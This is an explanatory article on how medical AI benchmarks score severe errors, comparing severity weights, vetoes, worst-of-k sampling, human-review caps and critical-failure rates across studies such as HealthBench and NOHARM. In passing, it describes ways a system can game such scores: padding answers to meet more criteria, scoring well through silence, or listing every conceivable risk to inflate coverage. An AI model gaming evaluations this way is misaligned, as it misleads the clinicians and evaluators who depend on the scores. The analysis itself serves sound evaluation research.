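The last two answers also show that once an answer has lost all its points, further dangerous advice does not lower its score. HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI benchmark built from clinicians' chats, avoids this flaw. As *InclusionMed* (2026) explains, only its final average has a lower limit, so a single answer can score below zero and pull the average down.

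A system can also buy back an error across cases, because one fatal answer barely moves the average of a large test.

An empty answer scores 0 on such a rubric, and a long one can score well because longer answers tend to meet more criteria. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, corrects for length on HealthBench Hard by subtracting about 7.8 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points at the same rate for shorter answers. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged about 1,700. The correction lowered KMed-31B from about 42 points to 25 and raised GPT-5.6-sol from about 39 to 41, putting GPT-5.6-sol ahead. Some of the extra length may have been useful to readers, so the size of the correction is also a judgment.

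Weights also magnify the judge's mistakes. In the example, a judge that overlooks a lethal dose raises the score by 0.33, while a mistake about a one-point criterion changes it by 0.03.

### Why silence has to count as an error

A safety score has to count omissions as well as harmful statements. If it penalized only harmful statements, a system that said nothing would get a perfect score. Yet when a doctor asks whether a patient needs urgent treatment, a missing answer can harm the patient just as badly as a wrong one.

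In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) built severity ratings from 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take, and three doctors rated each from 1 (taking the action could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An action counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it so.

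Across 20 recent language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. A hypothetical adviser who did nothing would have had a rate of 37%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a score that counted only harmful recommendations would have missed most of these errors and ranked the adviser who did nothing first.

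These figures describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan, so they are not rates of injury. The automated grader was also strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

The study's main score is a severity-weighted F1. Precision is the share of recommendations that experts considered appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the system recommended. Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. A system that recommends nothing has zero recall and scores zero. Recommending everything gives perfect recall, but the inappropriate actions lower precision. Wu and colleagues also tried penalizing long answers, which hardly changed the ranking of systems, unlike the order of the two models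 on HealthBench Hard.

Even when a severe error has a weight of 24, an answer can offset it by getting other actions right. Missing one severe action lowers recall less than missing four moderate ones (combined weight 32). An answer that names the right drug with the wrong dose can also get half credit. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of models. That is a good reason to trust the ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as harmful as a mild one.

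### Vetoes that fail the whole answer

A veto fails an answer for a single critical error, however good the rest of it is. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) applied a veto to 2,849 answers that Ministral-14B, a small language model, gave to medical questions. Five models, including Ministral-14B, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for each of seven kinds of harm, such as wrong information, bias and loss of privacy. The system classified an answer as critical if the median of the five scores for any kind of harm reached 0.4.

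The system also calculates a weighted average of the seven medians, with informational harm weighted at 0.25. An answer with maximum informational harm and no other harm would average only 0.25, but the veto would catch it.

The veto classified 13.4% of the answers to MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, as critical. The rate was 9.0% on MedMCQA, which uses Indian entrance exam questions, and 2.9% on the research questions in PubMedQA. These rates leave out 151 empty responses, 98 of them on MedQA. Counting them as failures would raise the MedQA rate to 21.9%. *InclusionMed* handles missing answers more safely by counting timeouts and invalid runs as failures.

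A veto prevents small successes from outweighing a severe error within an answer, but it also lets a single false flag fail a sound answer. Suppose an evaluator runs seven checks, each of which wrongly flags 2% of sound answers, and the checks err independently. The chance that a sound answer passes all seven is 0.98⁷, or 86.8%, so the veto fails about 13% of sound answers. If 10 of 1,000 answers contain critical errors and the checks catch all of them, about 141 answers fail, 131 of them wrongly. Each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.3% for the veto to fail only 2% of sound answers. If the checks tended to err on the same answers, fewer sound answers would fail.

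Taking the median of several judges reduces this problem. If each of five judges wrongly flags 10% of sound answers for each kind of harm, a single judge would fail 52% of sound answers across the seven kinds. With the median, an answer fails only if at least three judges flag it for the same kind of harm, which would cut the figure to about 6% if their errors were independent. But judges often share errors, as the earlier comparison of rubric judges found, so the gain is probably smaller.

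The median can also suppress correct warnings. If each of five judges independently recognizes a dangerous error 40% of the time, at least three of them do so only 32% of the time. In the No-Harm-Jury study, one judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, gave informational harm scores that averaged only 0.40 times the jury's mean. When that judge misses an error, three of the other four must catch it for the median to reflect it.

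Rubrics often contain small vetoes. A criterion that requires "all of the following" gives no credit if one item is missing, while "at least one of the following" gives full credit for any item. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split such criteria in HealthBench Professional into separate items and graded the same answers again. In the conversations affected, splitting the "all" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points, and splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered them by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the model and the judge. The ranking of six models stayed the same, but the changes in scores show that a rubric's wording can determine whether a system reaches a fixed pass mark.

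### The worst of several attempts

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a good average score may hide an occasional terrible answer. HealthBench's "worst-at-*k*" measure estimates how bad the worst answer is likely to be if a model answers *k* times.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and nine answers score 0.9 and one scores 0.1. The average is 0.82. A random sample of five answers includes the bad one half the time, so the expected worst score in the sample is 0.5. The worst score across all ten answers is 0.1.

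*A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* measured the expected worst score across repeated answers, using ten answers from each model to each of 60 medical cases. As the number of answers rose from one to ten, this score fell by about a third for MedGPT, a medical model, and by two thirds for Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B. Claude-3.7 scored below 0.1 with ten answers. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

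The measure rewards consistent answers, even mediocre ones. A model whose every answer scored 0.5 would tie with the one in the example at five attempts and beat it easily at ten, despite a much lower average. A model that makes the same dangerous error every time shows no decline as attempts increase, so the decline alone is a poor measure of safety.

Noise in the judge also lowers the worst score, because taking the minimum picks out the judge's harshest mistakes. If ten answers all deserve 0.7 and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest of the ten grades will average about 0.55, so a stable model would appear to lose 0.15. Grading each answer several times and averaging the grades would reduce the effect.

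Good attempts cannot make up for a bad one on the same question, but if each attempt is scored as a weighted sum, the good parts of an answer can still offset a severe error in it. Repeating a question also tests only one wording of it. Wu and colleagues tested each of their cases in ten further versions, changing details that should not have affected the advice, and every model did worse on them. The worst score across such versions is a closer guide to what a service will face when thousands of people describe the same problem in their own words.

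### A weighted basket that calls in a human

A system can send a doubtful answer to a person instead of failing it. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) examined such a scheme at the University of York in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*. In their prototype, one AI agent plays an anesthetist and lists a patient's risks before surgery. Other agents play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own lists. A judge model then compares the lists and gives five scores.

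| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share of the specialist's risks that the anesthetist also lists | 30% |
| Critical safety rules | 30% |
| Correctness and precision | 20% |
| Order of priority | 10% |
| Agreement on what to do | 10% |

If the anesthetist agent misses one critical rule, the judge can give at most 0.4 for critical rules, or 12 of 30 points. With full marks on everything else, the total would still be 82 out of 100, which counts as "medium" agreement. The researchers therefore cap the total at 69 whenever the agent misses a critical rule, and send the case to a human reviewer.

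Clegg and colleagues warn that in their own scheme a high score on one measure can dilute a low score on a more important one, and that anyone who sets weights should justify them with evidence. Some instructions are also vague. The prompt tells the judge to "penalise" inaccurate statements but doesn't say by how much. A demand for precise wording could send a case to review because the anesthetist agent wrote "low oxygen" without a number, although any anesthetist would know what to do.

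An agent could inflate its scores for coverage and critical rules by listing every conceivable risk. It would lose points for unsupported claims, but the instructions are vague, so it is hard to know how many points.

The cap also works only if one of the agents notices the problem. In the study's example, a patient has taken bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can make high levels of oxygen dangerous to the lungs years later. If neither the anesthetist agent nor the specialist agent finds the drug in the patient's record, they agree, the score stays high and no human reviews the case. The researchers were examining what evidence would justify trusting such a judge, so they don't report how often the prototype caught errors.

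Human review is a weaker safeguard if reviewers disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated language models' answers to mental health prompts. Only about 27% of the variation in a single expert's ratings reflected real differences between the answers. Averaging the ratings of three such experts would raise this to about 52%. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, partly because they followed different clinical approaches. If a scheme sends each of its hardest cases to one reviewer, the result may therefore depend on who reviews it.

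### A critical-failure rate beside the average

The simplest repair is to keep the average unchanged and separately report how often severe failures occur, as SimpleAudit does with its critical rate. This rate reveals severe failures that good answers elsewhere could hide in the average. A model can still score well by saying little unless omissions count as failures, which is why NOHARM's severe-harm rate includes them.

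Deciding what counts as severe is difficult. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added false medical claims to exam questions to see whether models would abandon correct answers. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 of the responses. A response counted as a "worst case" if the final answer was wrong, relied on the false claim and could cause serious harm. The worst-case rate depended heavily on the method used to combine the panel's ratings.

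| Rule for combining reviewers | Worst cases among 89 responses |
|---|---|
| The more cautious reviewer decides | 34 (38.2%) |
| Average of the reviewers | 30 (33.7%) |
| Both reviewers must agree | 18 (20.2%) |

The abstract gives only the highest figure. Reviewers gave identical ratings for correctness 93.8% of the time, but for potential harm only 62.5% of the time. The choice of rule matters even more than the table shows, because it could affect only the 64 responses with two reviewers.

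None of the three figures is a rate for ordinary use. When given a single false claim, the three models were wrong on 47% to 70% of all the benchmark's questions, but at least 84% of the reviewed answers were wrong. The reviewed sample therefore overrepresents answers that the false claims made wrong.

NOHARM's rule that all three doctors must agree is stricter than any of these. It keeps one unusually cautious doctor from raising the severe-harm rate, but it also leaves out actions that two of the three considered severe. The two studies' rates would therefore not be comparable even if both studies had asked the same questions.

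Automated judges have similar trouble assigning categories. In *WHBench* (2026), two language models graded answers about women's health as correct, partly correct or incorrect. They gave the same label only 51.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.238, but their rankings of the tested models correlated at 0.916. A buyer could use either judge to choose between models that rank far apart, but the share of answers labeled incorrect would depend on the judge.

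Estimating a failure rate reliably also requires many critical cases, and related cases add less information than independent ones. NOHARM's 1,100 items are 11 versions of each of 100 cases, and results for versions of the same case have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. The correction described earlier for related test cases reduces them to the equivalent of only about 116 to 183 independent items.

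A pass mark makes small samples and wrong labels a bigger problem. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on Australian clinical policy and gives a verdict only when the leading model's whole confidence interval is above or below 95%. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, got 127 of 137 questions right, with an interval of 87.1% to 96.0%, so there was no verdict. If the answer key were wrong on two of those 127 questions, correcting it would lower the top of the interval to 94.9%, and the verdict would be that models fail.

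### Errors that nobody listed

All these repairs start from errors that a judge has noticed. No weight, however large, affects an error that matches none of the criteria.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often this happens. They took a model's answers to medical questions, had another model insert a single error into each, and graded both versions with the benchmark's rubric. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, missed warnings and invented evidence. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

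On HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, the most common result was a tie between the two versions. Farrow and colleagues calculated how often the original scored higher, counting a tie as half, so a rubric that could not distinguish the versions would get 0.5. HealthBench did best with 0.599, and HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. In the sample tested, HealthBench averaged 11.45 criteria per question, while HealthBench Professional averaged only 2.16 and so had fewer chances to cover the fact that had changed.

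Rubrics were among the worst at detecting wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, although clinicians agreed strongly that such errors could change a patient's care. A rubric writer can easily anticipate an answer that fails to send someone to hospital, but can't list every wrong number. The study used planted errors, and models' natural errors may be easier or harder to detect.

Broad criteria such as "the answer is accurate" rely on the judge's own knowledge. On the measure above, criteria written for a particular question scored 0.61 and generic ones 0.54. The same concern applies to No-Harm-Jury, whose judges assess broad kinds of harm. These judges could notice an error nobody had anticipated, but only if they knew the correct fact.

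Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. When they added a criterion for each known kind of error, the judge detected 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of wrong treatments. But it also often flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones missing from its training data. They also tried checking each claim in an answer against search results. Among 380 pairs that had tied under the rubric, this check flagged the planted error about 78% of the time. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flagged claims may have been wrong, but a veto based on this check would have failed more than half of the original answers. The check is more useful for choosing which claims a clinician should look at.

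Missing criteria may be common. Dixit and Hosseini asked five language models to look for flaws in HealthBench Professional's rubrics. For 89.1% of conversations, a majority of the models judged that the rubric lacked a criterion the user's request implied. That estimate is uncertain because the models often disagreed about which rubrics were flawed and no human checked their verdicts.

### The repairs compared

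| Repair | Constant strategy that can score well | Can small successes outweigh a severe error? | Effect of judge noise | Errors nobody listed | Best case for using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity weights | Long answers that cover everything | Yes, unless the penalty is as large as all the points available | Large for heavily weighted criteria | Missed | Comparing systems whose errors differ in severity, with weights that someone can defend |
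| Veto | Silence, unless omissions count | No, within an answer | Each added check fails more sound answers | Missed, unless a broad check prompts the judge to notice | One error makes the answer unusable, and the checks rarely raise false flags |
| Worst of *k* attempts | The same mediocre answer every time | Not across attempts, but possibly within one | Makes stable systems look unstable | Missed | Many people will ask the same question |
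| Weighted basket with human review | Listing every conceivable risk | Yes, unless a cap applies | Causes needless reviews or skips necessary ones | Missed, unless a case reaches a reviewer who notices | Doubtful cases are few, and qualified reviewers have time for them |
| Separate critical-failure rate | Silence, unless omissions count | No | Can nearly double or halve the rate | Missed | There are many independent critical cases and a fixed rule for what counts as severe |
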